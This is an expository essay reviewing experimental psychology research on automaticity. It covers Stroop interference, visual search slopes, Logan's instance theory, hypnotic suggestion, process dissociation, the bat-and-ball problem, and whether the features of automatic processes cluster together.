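- Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, found that hidden flashes of "Red Bull" slightly increased preference for the drink on average. The effect was twice as strong in people who seek out excitement and absent in those who don't.
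- For BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?*, Wolfgang Stroebe, one of the original researchers, helped to run a public test with 98 people. It found no significant effect, although many of the participants said they weren't thirsty despite having eaten crisps.
- Huestegge, in a conference poster titled *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, reported hints of an effect among 230 people. A second experiment made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible and found none.

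The last result is the most damaging, because those participants were in exactly the state that was supposed to make the hidden name effective. The related claim that hunger draws attention to food is also in doubt. Moors cites a study in which hungry people attended more to food words than others did, but *No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* (Neal, Pepper and colleagues, 2023) reports two replication studies that found no such effect. The thirst study is therefore much weaker evidence that automatic effects can depend on goals than the colour-cue experiments are.

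### Wu's account and the driver

In *On Automaticity and Control*, Wayne Wu classifies each feature of an action by whether the agent intended it, rather than classifying the whole process as intentional or unintentional. On his account, a process is fully automatic only if none of its features is controlled.

The test works well for much of driving. If a woman means to drive home and does, the trip is controlled with respect to its destination. If she means to drive to the pharmacy but absent-mindedly takes her usual turn for home, the turn is automatic with respect to where it leads, though she is still driving intentionally. The exact pressure of her foot on the pedal is automatic on both trips because she never intended any particular pressure.

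Braking at a red light is harder to classify, because she may not have separately decided to brake. Wu suggests that people usually intend to do one thing by way of another, so an intention to drive home might include stopping at red lights. If it does, the braking is controlled; otherwise it is automatic. In the discussion below Wu's post, Joshua Shepherd asked how much detail an intention contains. A golfer's intention to swing sets off a familiar sequence of movements, and Shepherd saw no strong causal reason to treat the swing as intended but not the sequence. Wu replied that he had no strong feeling about where to draw the line.

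Ellen Fridland raised a different problem in the same discussion. She counts even the fine details of skilled movement as controlled, because practice has shaped them and they respond to changing conditions. If a rally driver eases off the brake as her tyres start to slip, Fridland would call the adjustment controlled, while Wu would call it automatic unless the driver intended it. Wu accepts that "control" has several meanings, and adds that skill sometimes means making as much as possible automatic, so that a pianist can play the notes without thinking about them while she shapes the nuances.

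Wu also suggests that cognitive scientists could replace "intention" in his definition with another representation of a goal. Suppose the driver is looking for a petrol station's red sign, and her attention jumps to a pedestrian's red coat. She never intended to look at the coat, so the jump is automatic in that respect under the original definition. But if her search has set her visual system for red, the revised definition would count the jump as controlled insofar as it went to something red.

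## How much attention a process needs

Efficiency concerns how much attention a process needs. Braking, for example, may need less than parking. Attention also has a direction, which changes when a red coat catches a driver's eye. Moors notes that amount and direction are only partly independent, because directing attention to a place takes some attention, though perhaps not much.

Speed is also distinct from how much attention a process needs. Someone can solve a sum in a second by concentrating hard, or stroll for an hour while thinking about work. Researchers still sometimes use speed to measure automaticity. In *From Controlled to Automatic Processes and Back Again*, Fabio, Caprì and Romano (2019) gave 120 people sheets of clock faces and two minutes per sheet to mark every clock that showed four o'clock. The average number of correct marks rose from about 28 on the first sheet to about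 35 on the third, which the researchers took as a sign of growing automaticity. The participants had improved, but they had no second task, so the result doesn't show whether they needed less attention.

### The cost of each extra item

One way to measure efficiency is to see how much longer a search takes with each added item. If people respond in 500 milliseconds with one item in memory and in 620 with four, each extra item adds 40 milliseconds. Psychologists call this figure the slope of the search. A slope near zero means that extra items barely slow the search.

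In one version of Schneider and Shiffrin's 1977 search experiments, each trial had only one display. In the varied condition, where a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next, response times rose linearly with the number of items people had to remember or scan. The slope was twice as steep when the target was absent. Checking items one by one would produce this pattern, because people can stop when they find the target, on average about halfway through, but must check every item to conclude that it is absent. In the consistent condition, the number of items on the screen had no effect on response times, and the number in memory had little.

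Schneider and colleagues describe a similar contrast for the meanings of words. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people memorised up to four category names and then decided whether either of two words belonged to one of the categories. The slope was 92 milliseconds for "yes" answers and 202 for "no" answers when the categories varied, but only 2 and 10 when they were consistent.

Even a lot of practice doesn't flatten the slope if the practice is inconsistent. In memory searches that Kristofferson studied over 30 days, the slope with varied targets was 36.8 milliseconds per item in the first five days and 36.0 in the last five. With consistent targets, it fell from 28 to 19. People in the varied condition did get faster overall, so speed can improve even when each extra item adds about as much time as before. In the consistent condition, each extra item still added 19 milliseconds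 after practice, so practice can make a search less demanding without removing the demand entirely.

Practice can have a large effect that accuracy scores don't show. Shiffrin and Schneider trained four people to find consonants. When the participants' accuracy seemed to level off at about 90%, the researchers shortened each display from 200 to 120 milliseconds. After 600 more trials, the participants found about 82% of the targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that people checking items one by one would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

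### Doing two things at once

A flat slope shows that extra items cost little, but the search as a whole might still need attention. To test this, researchers use the dual-task method and calculate

dual-task cost = performance on the task alone − performance on it during the second task

In an experiment by Schneider and Fisk, people watched a rapid series of displays, each with four characters arranged in a square. On one diagonal they searched for a particular digit among other digits, and the target varied between trials. On the other they searched for any letter among digits, a task that never changed. They could do both searches together with no noticeable loss. When the target varied on both diagonals, accuracy on each fell 10 to 15% below its single-task level, and even long training didn't eliminate the drop.

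Fisk and Schneider got a similar result with a harder combination. Their participants held a string of digits in memory while judging whether each of 16 words named a four-footed animal, a body part, a fruit or a piece of furniture. At first the participants thought this was impossible. After training, they could do both tasks with a performance loss of less than 2%, but not when the categories varied.

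These experiments support the idea that consistent practice reduces the need for attention, but two tasks may also not interfere with each other simply because they use different resources. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, notes that many theorists had come to believe that people have several kinds of mental resource rather than a single pool of attention. Typing from a page while repeating speech, for example, uses the eyes and hands for one task and the ears and voice for the other. Separate resources are a less likely explanation for Schneider and Fisk's result, because both of their searches were visual.

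The other complication is that the two targets never appeared at the same moment. Schneider and Fisk trained two people to search for words from a consistent category and for varied digits at the same time, until they could do both without loss. When a word target and a digit target then appeared together, performance was 46% worse for words and 34% worse for digits than when the targets came at least four seconds apart. Another 1,000 trials, most with simultaneous or nearly simultaneous targets, reduced the digit deficit to 14%. Watching for targets thus needed almost no attention well before processing a detected target did.

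Researchers can also reduce a person's capacity without adding a task. At a blood alcohol level of 0.1%, detection fell by 2.2% in a consistent search and by 9.6% in a varied one. It fell by 28.3% when people doing a varied search also had to follow an inconsistent response rule. After fifty minutes of continuous searching, accuracy dropped clearly only in the varied condition. The agreement between such different methods makes it more plausible that they all measure a need for attention.

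### A race between memories

One explanation of these results is that people gradually withdraw attention from a task as they practise it. Logan reports the criticism that this explains little without an account of what people learn. He proposes that they learn solutions. For example, a child at first has to count to work out 4 + 3, but after meeting the sum often enough, she can remember that the answer is 7 instead of counting.

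Logan's theory assumes that attending to something is enough to store a memory of it, though perhaps a poor one, and that attending to it again is enough to retrieve what the person has stored about it. It also assumes that each encounter leaves a separate memory, or "instance", so a child who has solved 4 + 3 ten times has ten memories of it. Whenever she sees the sum, she starts retrieving each of the ten memories and counting at the same time, and she answers with whichever finishes first.

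More memories make a fast finish more likely, even if no single memory gets faster. Suppose each retrieval time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 milliseconds. The probability that one memory takes longer than t milliseconds is e^(−t/1000). If the memories are independent, the probability that all ten take longer is

(e^(−t/1000))¹⁰ = e^(−t/100)

The time taken by the fastest of ten memories also follows an exponential distribution. Its mean is 100 milliseconds, a tenth of the mean for a single memory. With 20 memories the mean is 50 milliseconds, so the second ten encounters save far less time than the first ten did.

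Suppose the child also starts a calculation that always takes 500 milliseconds. With one stored memory, the calculation finishes first about 61% of the time (e^(−0.5)), and the average response takes about 393 milliseconds. With ten memories, it finishes first less than 1% of the time, and the average is about 99 milliseconds. The child can still count, but she almost always remembers the answer before she finishes.

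This pattern of large early gains and small later ones is typical of learning. It usually fits a power function,

RT = a + bN^(−c)

where RT is the response time, N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time the person can reach, b is how much there is to gain, and c is the rate of learning. In the exponential example without the calculation, a is zero, b is 1,000 and c is 1. Logan proved that the fastest of N retrievals follows a power function for a broad class of distributions. He also predicted that the spread of response times would shrink at the same rate, c, as their average.

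The theory suggests a different interpretation of search slopes. Logan simulated races between memories and calculations of different speeds. On the first trial, the slowest calculations produced responses 97 milliseconds later than the fastest ones. By the 32nd, the gap was 15 milliseconds. If the fast and slow calculations were searches through one item and five items, the slope would have fallen from about 24 milliseconds per item to about 4, even though the search had not improved. Similarly, a second task might stop interfering because people no longer rely on the calculation it would have interfered with.

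It also explains why practice has to be consistent. If "K" is a target today and a distractor tomorrow, memories of earlier trials conflict, and people have to keep searching.

### Strengthening the procedure instead

The main alternative is that practice improves the procedure itself. In John Anderson's view, as Moors describes it, people who repeat the same steps store them as a procedure they can later retrieve and apply directly, even to new material. If the material also stays the same, they store the answers too.

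The two views differ most clearly over problems that people haven't practised. In one of Logan's tasks, people checked sums such as E + 5 = J by counting five letters on from E. If they had strengthened the counting procedure, they should also be faster at a new problem, such as G + 5 = L, but if they had stored answers, they should have to count. Logan cites many search studies in which practice helped with the trained items but not with others, which favours his view. But Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) also accept that people move from applying rules to retrieving examples, so the two views partly agree. Moors adds that either kind of learning can in principle explain success on new items, which makes it hard to design a decisive experiment.

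Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, kept Logan's shift from calculation to memory but rejected the idea that the two race on each trial. His participants practised an invented operation, such as 4 # 17. They subtracted 4 from 17, added 1, and added the result to 17 to get 31. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they were retrieving every answer from memory. Response times followed one power function on trials where people calculated and another where they remembered, but no single power function fitted all the trials together. Rickard argues that this is because people choose one method at the start of each trial, so the overall average combines two learning curves in proportions that change as more problems switch to memory.

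This counts against Logan's race model, because his simulations showed that a race should keep the overall curve close to a power function. Logan's own results for letter sums had also departed from the predicted curve, particularly when people had to count four or five letters. He suggested that some participants had started using memory tricks partway through. Rickard's theory doesn't require that assumption. Rickard also proposes that practice strengthens one memory for each problem instead of adding separate ones, but his experiments didn't test that directly.

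The dispute affects what "efficient" means for a practised skill. For Rickard, retrieving an answer depends heavily on attention, and people can complete only one retrieval at a time. Someone who remembers that 4 # 17 is 31 needs one retrieval where she used to need three, so the task takes less attention overall, although the remaining step still requires it. Cohen, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland also treat the need for attention as a matter of degree. In their simulated neural networks, practice gradually strengthens connections, and attention still affects how well those connections work. Logan's theory also requires attention, because a memory enters the race only if the person attends to the stimulus.

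### Reading a word without attending to it

Reading is a good test of whether a highly practised process still needs attention. Adults have seen common words thousands of times, and the Stroop task suggests that they read these words even when they only intend to name a colour.

Labuschagne and Besner (2015), in *Automaticity revisited*, compared words that only suggest a colour, such as "sky" and "lemon", with neutral words such as "keg". Forty people named the colour of the letters, which never matched the colour the word suggested. In one block, all the letters had the same colour, and small lines above and below marked their positions an eighth of a second before the word appeared. In the other block, the lines marked a single letter, which differed in colour from the rest, and people named only that letter's colour. In both blocks, digits and symbols filled the gaps between letters.

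When every letter was marked, people took 630 milliseconds for words like "sky" and 608 for neutral words, a 22-millisecond delay that must have come from the word's meaning. When only one letter was marked, the times were 690 and 689 milliseconds. The slower responses in this second block should have given the meaning more time to interfere, especially since the delay in the first block appeared only among people's slower responses. People were also slower to name blue when the previous word had been "sky", but only in the first block.

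If Labuschagne and Besner are right, people can take in a word's meaning without intending to, but still need attention to do so. Participants had no reason to read the words, yet the words affected them only when their attention covered all the letters. The cues changed where people attended, not how much attention they had available, so the result is compatible with Fisk and Schneider's finding that people could categorise words during a demanding memory task. Reading a word may need very little attention, as long as that attention covers the whole word.

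Other researchers think that people process a word's meaning regardless of where their attention is. Augustinova and colleagues also marked and coloured single letters, but the meanings of the words interfered as much as usual. Labuschagne and Besner reply that those words had no gaps between their letters, so attention could easily have spread from one letter to its neighbours. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that the effect of meaning disappears only in rather unusual displays. Moors points out that the effect could also disappear because people take in a meaning without attention but need attention for that meaning to affect their response.

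Colour words interfere with naming a patch of colour even when they appear elsewhere on the screen, and Brown and colleagues concluded that people can read without spatial attention. Waechter and colleagues answered that naming a colour is easy enough that attention stays spread across the screen. In support of this, Robidoux and colleagues found that pointing people to the right location helped them less when naming colours than when reading aloud.

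Much of the disagreement, as Moors describes it, is about whether people process information without attending to it or their attention shifts to it. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded to a central letter and tried to ignore the letters beside it. Responses took about 460 milliseconds when the other letters signalled the same response and 555 when they signalled the opposite one. The effect was smaller when the other letters were further away, as it would be if attention were spreading out from the centre. Hearing one's own name in an ignored conversation looks more like processing without attention, though the listener's attention may occasionally wander to that conversation.

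Familiarity can make up for some missing attention. In a study Moors reviews, Risko and colleagues found that directing attention away from a word's location did less harm if people had already seen the word in the experiment. A physically stronger stimulus can also help. In another study she cites, unattended stimuli needed 50% more contrast to match attended ones. This complicates comparisons of efficiency, because a familiar word in bold print may need less attention than a rare one in faint print, even if people read both in the same way.

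## Whether a process can be stopped or changed

A reader may need very little attention to read a word, but that doesn't settle whether she can choose not to read it. Her reading counts as controlled only if she has a goal to prevent, change or interrupt it and that goal succeeds. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the reading is uncontrollable, because another method might have worked.

People can also control how a process affects their behaviour without controlling the process itself. For example, a man may stop humming a tune and still hear it in his head.

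### Reading words in the Stroop task

The best-known evidence that people can't stop a practised process is the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour. Besner and MacLeod (2024), in *On the Association Between Intention and Visual Word Identification*, found that nine cognition textbooks consistently drew this lesson from the delay. But people who see "green" in red ink rarely say "green", so they can control what they say even if they can't keep the word from delaying them.

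It is harder to tell whether people can stop themselves from reading the word. In *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity*, Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997) compared words printed entirely in colour with words that had one coloured letter and the rest in grey. Sixty-four students pressed a key to identify the colour. When the whole word was coloured, they were 103 milliseconds slower if it named a different colour than if it named the same one. When only one letter was coloured, the difference was 72 milliseconds. Matching words give people a reason to read, because reading them leads to the right answer. The researchers therefore replaced the matching words with nonwords such as "grend" in a second experiment, with 64 new students. The interference was then 34 milliseconds with full colouring and −1 millisecond with a single coloured letter.

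Besner and colleagues concluded that people do not have to take in a word's meaning, but the response times behind the second result don't prove on their own that anyone stopped reading. Students took about as long to answer conflicting words with one coloured letter (783 milliseconds) as with full colouring (777). The interference disappeared because they became slower on the nonwords, from 743 to 784 milliseconds. These times make sense if a single letter's colour takes about 40 milliseconds longer to judge and the loss of interference saves about as much on conflicting words.

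Besner and MacLeod cite several later experiments in which singling out one letter reduced interference from colour words. The effect on words like "sky" remains in dispute. Besner and MacLeod also accept that singling out a letter may disrupt an earlier step, such as recognising the other letters, so that the reader never starts to process the word's meaning.

The experimenter changed the display by colouring the letter, and the students were trying to ignore the word in both conditions. The result therefore shows that reading depends on the display, but it doesn't show whether a goal can stop reading.

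An experiment by Bauer and Besner, which Besner and MacLeod describe, comes closer because it changed only the instructions. With the same displays, words interfered when people pressed a different button for each of two colours, but not when they pressed one button if a target colour was present and another if it was absent. Tzelgov and colleagues found that interference also shrinks as conflicting words become more common, perhaps because people learn that reading the words doesn't help. These results show that a person's task and expectations affect the interference, but not that someone doing the ordinary task can get rid of it by trying.

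### Looking away, blurring and hypnosis

Palfi, Parris and colleagues (2022), in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*, tested whether people could deliberately reduce the interference. In the first experiment, 57 students did the Stroop task with no strategy and with each of four strategies. Interference was 78 milliseconds with no strategy. Looking away from the word reduced it by 65 milliseconds, and blurring their vision reduced it by 33. Focusing on a single letter reduced it by 9, too little to distinguish from no effect, and keeping the instructions in mind did not reduce it. Looking away and blurring also reduced interference in a second experiment with 34 people.

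People can therefore reduce Stroop interference when they want to, but these strategies work by making the word harder to see. They don't show that people can stop themselves from reading a word they see clearly. The strategies also didn't speed up responses to conflicting words. Students answered these in 808 milliseconds with no strategy, 815 when looking away and 821 when blurring their vision. Most of the reduction in interference came from slower responses to neutral words.

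Hypnosis has produced a more useful change. Raz, Shapiro and colleagues (2002), in *Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference*, tested 16 highly suggestible people and 16 less suggestible ones, with and without a suggestion meant to hinder their reading. The suggestion was that words would look like meaningless characters after the hypnosis ended. According to a follow-up by Raz, Landzberg and colleagues, *Posthypnotic suggestion and the modulation of Stroop interference under cycloplegia*, highly suggestible people eliminated the interference. Several independent laboratories have since replicated a reduction, though Palfi and colleagues estimate that the suggestion usually removes about half of the interference. Unlike looking away, the suggestion speeds up responses to conflicting words.

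The follow-up used eye drops to keep people from blurring their vision, and the suggestion still worked, although some people may have kept a little ability to refocus. But the suggestion probably doesn't stop people from reading. In two experiments by Augustinova and Ferrand, it reduced the interference from colour words without reliably changing that from words like "sky". When Palfi and colleagues combined the two results, they found evidence that the suggestion doesn't affect the second kind of interference. If so, people still take in what the words mean but are better at keeping the wrong colour name from competing with the right one.

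In *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?*, Palfi, Parris and colleagues then tested whether highly suggestible people could do the same thing deliberately. In a pilot experiment, the suggestion cut interference from 60 milliseconds to 26, while a request to imagine the words as meaningless cut it by only 9, which was inconclusive. But in the preregistered main experiment, the suggestion and the request worked equally well. People felt more in control when following the request.

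The researchers' "cold control" theory predicts this result. According to the theory, a person who responds to a hypnotic suggestion carries out an ordinary intention without being aware of having it. The person would therefore be controlling the change even though it feels as if it is simply happening. The equal reductions fit the theory, but they don't show that there is a hidden intention. According to a rival theory, expecting the words to look meaningless is enough without any intention, and people had similar expectations in both conditions.

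### When it is too late to stop

A process may be easy to interrupt at first and impossible to interrupt later. The stop-signal task measures this. In Logan and Cowan's version, as Kleinsorge describes it, people press a key to identify a letter, but on a quarter of the trials a sound played 50 to 500 milliseconds after the letter signals them not to press.

Logan and Cowan treat the outcome as a race between going and stopping. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so they have to infer how long stopping takes. Suppose the sound comes 200 milliseconds after the letter, and people press the key anyway on 40% of those trials. If the sound doesn't affect the process of going, these key presses should be the fastest 40% of the responses people would have made without it. Suppose also that, on trials without the sound, people make 40% of their responses within 450 milliseconds of the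 letter. Stopping must then finish about 450 milliseconds after the letter, so it takes about 250 milliseconds.

The same task can show whether part of a process is unstoppable. People are usually more likely to stop if the sound comes earlier, but if nothing can interrupt part of the process, moving the sound earlier within that part doesn't make stopping more likely. Kleinsorge warns that the estimates can be wrong if the letter and the sound interfere with each other, or if people change their strategy because they expect to have to stop. Stopping successfully also shows control only of the key press, since someone who keeps her finger still may have finished identifying the letter.

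### Separating two influences on one answer

Kleinsorge observes that almost no behaviour reflects a single process. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed the process dissociation procedure to estimate how much of a response is controlled and how much is automatic. It compares a situation in which both influences lead to the same answer with one in which they conflict.

Suppose people study a list that includes "motel" and later have to complete "mot__". Let C be the probability that they consciously remember the studied word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under the inclusion instruction, they try to use a word from the list, and otherwise write the first word they think of. They will write "motel" if they remember it or if, having failed to remember it, they think of it anyway:

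inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

Under the exclusion instruction, they must avoid words from the list. They will write "motel" only if it comes to mind and they don't remember studying it:

exclusion = A(1 − C)

If people write "motel" 80% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, subtracting the second equation from the first gives C = .80 − .30 = .50. Then A = .30 / (1 − .50) = .60.

The value of C is reliable only if both influences are equally strong under the two instructions. If people search their memories less carefully under exclusion, for example, the result of the subtraction will be wrong. For A to be reliable, the two influences must also be independent, meaning that "motel" comes to mind automatically just as often when people remember it as when they don't.

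The data can't confirm this independence. The word came to mind without being remembered 30% of the time. In the 50% of cases where people did remember it, nobody knows how often it would also have come to mind automatically. A could therefore be anywhere from .30, if it never would have, to .80, if it always would have. If we assume independence, the rate is 60% in those cases, which adds .30 and brings A to .60.

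Even if .60 is correct, we can't tell from it which features of automaticity are present. The equations define A by what happens when conscious memory fails to guide the answer. People may be fully aware of "motel" as they write it down. The word may also have come to mind only because they intended to complete "mot__", and retrieving it may have taken some attention. A researcher could test efficiency by adding a demanding second task and checking whether A stays the same. To test intention, she would have to find out whether the word comes to mind when people have no reason to look for one.

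### Control over what people don't notice

Some theorists have assumed that people can counteract a process only if they are conscious of it. Moors cites two kinds of evidence against this.

In studies from 2008 and 2009, Simon van Gaal and colleagues showed people hidden signals to stop or withhold a response. The signals sometimes made people stop and sometimes only slowed them down. Slowing is at best partial control, since the response still occurs. As with hidden task cues, participants were unaware of the signals but may have been aware of a goal to obey them.

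The other evidence concerns a conscious goal. Verwijmeren and colleagues (2013) found that subliminal advertising had less influence on people's choices if they had been warned about it. The warned people knew that they wanted to resist, but were unaware of the hidden advertisement. They may have succeeded by choosing more carefully in general, which would reduce the advertisement's effect on the choice without stopping them from processing it. It is also uncertain whether there was an influence to weaken, because experiments on hidden brand names have had mixed results.

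### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, for a total of $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue that people can't control their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem, even though the process that produces it starts intentionally. As the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts their argument, people think of 10 cents only when they intend to solve the problem, not merely when they hear it. But no experimental manipulation has made people who try to solve it start with a different wrong answer, such as 8 or 13 cents.

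People intend to solve the problem, but they don't intend to think of 10 cents in particular. Wu would presumably call the solving controlled and that first answer automatic. The evidence that the answer is uncontrollable is also indirect. Experimenters failed to change it, but that doesn't show that people can't resist it, and people can reject 10 cents before they reply.

Not everyone's first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for an initial answer under time pressure while they held something else in memory, then let them think again. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time. This counts against the idea that the wrong answer always comes first, but it doesn't show that people can control that answer, because someone who immediately thinks of 5 cents may never have had to suppress 10.

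### Skills that adjust themselves

Ellen Fridland, who disagreed with Wu about whether the fine details of skilled movement are controlled, argues that automatic skills remain sensitive to a person's goals. She draws on research by Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan on how people correct their movements. People mostly correct the errors that threaten their goal and let the others go. If the brain were following an exact planned path for the hand, it would correct every departure from that path. A waiter whose arm is bumped, for example, keeps the tray level but may let his elbow end up somewhere new.

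This is good evidence that automatic movements are not fixed routines, but weaker evidence that people can stop or change them at will. The waiter's goal concerns the tray, and he may have no goal about his elbow. His arm can adjust very well to keep the tray level and still be hard for him to move in an unfamiliar way. The same distinction applies to claims that primed goals guide behaviour flexibly.

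People can also change these skills deliberately, but more slowly, through practice. A typist can choose to practise a new keyboard layout, though she won't become fluent in an afternoon. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants knew that their targets and distractors had swapped roles, but still needed long practice to adjust.

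## Whether the features come as a package

Four cases from the research on single features show how differently "automatic" processes can behave.

| Case | Unaware | Unintentional | Efficient | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled typing | Yes, of the finger movements | No | Mostly | No |
| Masked priming | Yes, of the prime | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Reading the word in a Stroop task | No, people see the word | Yes, they mean only to name the colour | Disputed | Disputed |
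| Thinking of "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem | Partly: they know the answer, but perhaps not how they got it | No, they mean to solve the problem | Probably | Disputed |

None of these processes clearly has all four features, and typing and Stroop reading are nearly opposites. The psychologist Yamaguchi notes that evidence has accumulated against the idea that interference like that in the Stroop task comes from processing that is "purely" automatic in every respect.

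But psychologists study such cases partly because they are hard to classify, and simpler ones are easy to find. A person's pupils narrow in bright light without her noticing, intending it, paying attention or being able to stop it. Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head has none of these four features. A defender of the looser package view could say that most mental processes are like one of these two, and that the four in the table are exceptions.

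### What a counterexample can refute

One sound exception refutes the claim that a feature always comes with another, but it says little about how strongly the two correlate. Suppose psychologists could list 100 mental processes, and found that people are unaware of half of them and that half are efficient. Suppose also that 45 processes have both features, 45 have neither, 5 are only unaware and 5 are only efficient. The correlation between the features is then

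(45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / (50 × 50) = 0.80

This is a very strong correlation, but ten processes still have one feature without the other. If each of the four combinations had 25 processes, the correlation would be zero. A researcher who collected only mixed processes would find plenty in both cases, and couldn't tell from her collection whether the features were correlated.

Moors mainly tests the strict package view, the view that goals, attention and consciousness always go together. For this to be true, each must be both necessary and sufficient for the next.

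Current goals aren't necessary for attention, because past rewards and past choices also direct it. Moors describes an experiment by Vogt and colleagues in which participants alternated between two tasks. They had to respond to the words "ship" and "field" in one task, and these words also drew their attention in the other task, where they were irrelevant. Goals aren't always sufficient either. Someone searching a crowd for a friend can't attend to the sight of him if he isn't there.

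The link between attention and consciousness is harder to assess. People who are busy with one thing often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. People also tend to miss a stimulus that appears about 200 milliseconds after one that has taken up their attention. But perhaps they see these things and immediately forget them, as Jeremy Wolfe suggested for inattentional blindness. Jesse Prinz objected that people in memory experiments usually know they saw something and can't say what it was, whereas people with inattentional blindness report seeing nothing. Even if Prinz is right, these experiments show only that attention is sometimes necessary for consciousness. People can sometimes report the gist of a scene they weren't attending to, which suggests consciousness without attention, but critics doubt that their attention was completely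 elsewhere.

There is better evidence that attention is not sufficient for consciousness. In masked priming, attention can strengthen the effect of a word that people still can't see. Moors also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which pictures of nudes that people were unaware of drew their attention according to their sexual preference.

Her case is weakest on whether goals need consciousness, because participants given hidden task cues and stop signals may have been aware of the goals themselves.

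Moors's review is enough to reject the strict package view, but it also gives a reason to expect the features to cluster somewhat. She accepts that goals influence attention and that attention makes awareness more likely. If so, processes that serve a person's goals should tend to get more attention and reach awareness more often than other processes. Other influences could cancel out this tendency, but it would be surprising if the features were completely independent.

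### Adding up to a threshold

Moors proposes instead that the factors are related through their effect on the quality of a mental representation. To process a word, for example, a person needs a representation of it that is good enough to use. Its quality depends on how strongly and how long it is active, and perhaps on how distinct it is from others. A bright or long-lasting stimulus improves the quality, and so does attention. It also helps if the representation was already partly active because the person recently saw the word, expects it or is looking for it.

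On this account, a representation has to reach one threshold of quality before a person can process it unconsciously, and a higher one before she can process it consciously. Consciousness is therefore mainly a result of high quality, while attention and stimulus strength are among the causes of that quality.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let

quality = stimulus strength + duration + attention + prior activation

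and suppose that unconscious processing requires a quality of 4 and conscious processing a quality of 8. Someone is looking at a screen on which the word "lemon" appears.

| The word | Strength | Duration | Attention | Prior activation | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, brief, ignored | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | No processing |
| Faint, brief, attended | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | Unconscious processing |
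| Bold, brief, ignored | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Unconscious processing |
| Faint, brief, attended, expected | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Conscious processing |
| Bold, long, ignored | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | Conscious processing |

A researcher who used only faint, brief words would conclude that people need attention to process them, but with bold words she would conclude that the same process doesn't need attention. This is why Moors thinks that comparing how much attention two processes need is uninformative unless everything else is equal. The same problem weakens any general rule drawn from individual experiments, since an experiment in which attention seemed necessary for consciousness may have used a stimulus too weak to be consciously perceived without it.

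Some findings fit this account well. Bruchmann and colleagues found that people could be conscious of an unattended stimulus if it was unmasked and lasted long enough, but remained unaware of an attended one that was brief and masked. Tzur and Frost found that making a prime brighter made up for showing the mask sooner.

It is less clear that the factors add up. In another experiment Moors cites, priming increased as the time before the mask got longer, and it increased more steeply for high-contrast primes. Moors takes this to suggest an additive effect, but the steeper increase suggests that contrast multiplies the effect of time, or that priming is not proportional to quality. If contrast and time added up and priming were proportional to quality, higher contrast would increase priming by the same amount at every interval. In either case, the factors can still compensate for each other,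 but not as simply as in the toy example.

Moors says that researchers still need to test the account more systematically. They don't know where the thresholds lie, whether processing a word's meaning requires higher quality than processing its colour, or how far one factor can compensate for another. On the radical version of the account, no single factor is necessary, while on a weaker version a person needs some attention, though a little can be enough.

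High quality may also not be enough for consciousness. In some experiments, priming and the visibility of the prime change in different ways over the same range of timings, which is hard to explain if both depend on quality alone. Consciousness may require a further step, such as storing the stimulus in working memory. Moors suggests that higher quality might make this step possible.

The quality of a representation is also hard to measure. Researchers sometimes infer it from the size of the priming effect, but then they can't use it to explain that effect. Recordings of brain activity are a more independent measure, but some researchers treat the same activity as a sign of attention, which makes it difficult to separate quality from attention.

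### Two types of thinking

The package view has been most influential in theories that divide thinking into two types. Evans and Stanovich (2013) observe that authors in many fields have drawn this distinction, often without knowing of each other's work. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised the names "System 1" and "System 2". Many researchers now prefer "Type 1" and "Type 2" because they doubt that either is a single system. Type 1 thinking is commonly described as unconscious, unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable, and Type 2 thinking as the opposite in all four respects.

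David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized this description in 2018. According to *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, they objected that nobody had ever measured whether the features go together, and gave examples of processes that mix them. For instance, most people wrongly think that more English words begin with "k" than have it as their third letter, because words that begin with "k" come to mind more easily. People find this conclusion hard to resist, but they reach it only if they intend to judge how common the words are.

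Some unconscious learning has been counted as inefficient because people can take a long time to pick up a skill that they could have learned quickly from an explicit rule. This is a weaker example of the features separating. Learning can be slow without needing much attention at any given moment, so the example may show a dissociation between awareness and speed rather than between awareness and efficiency.

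In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a whole class of theories instead of any particular one. They said that a two-type theory doesn't need all the features to go together and could rest on a single difference between the types.

In *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, Stanovich and Toplak had already suggested defining Type 1 processing by its autonomy, meaning roughly that it runs whenever the right stimulus appears, without direction from higher-level control. In their account, the key feature of Type 2 processing is decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. For example, someone who wants an apple from a tree can imagine knocking it down with a stone without coming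 to believe that it has fallen. On this view, properties such as speed may correlate with one type or the other but do not define it.

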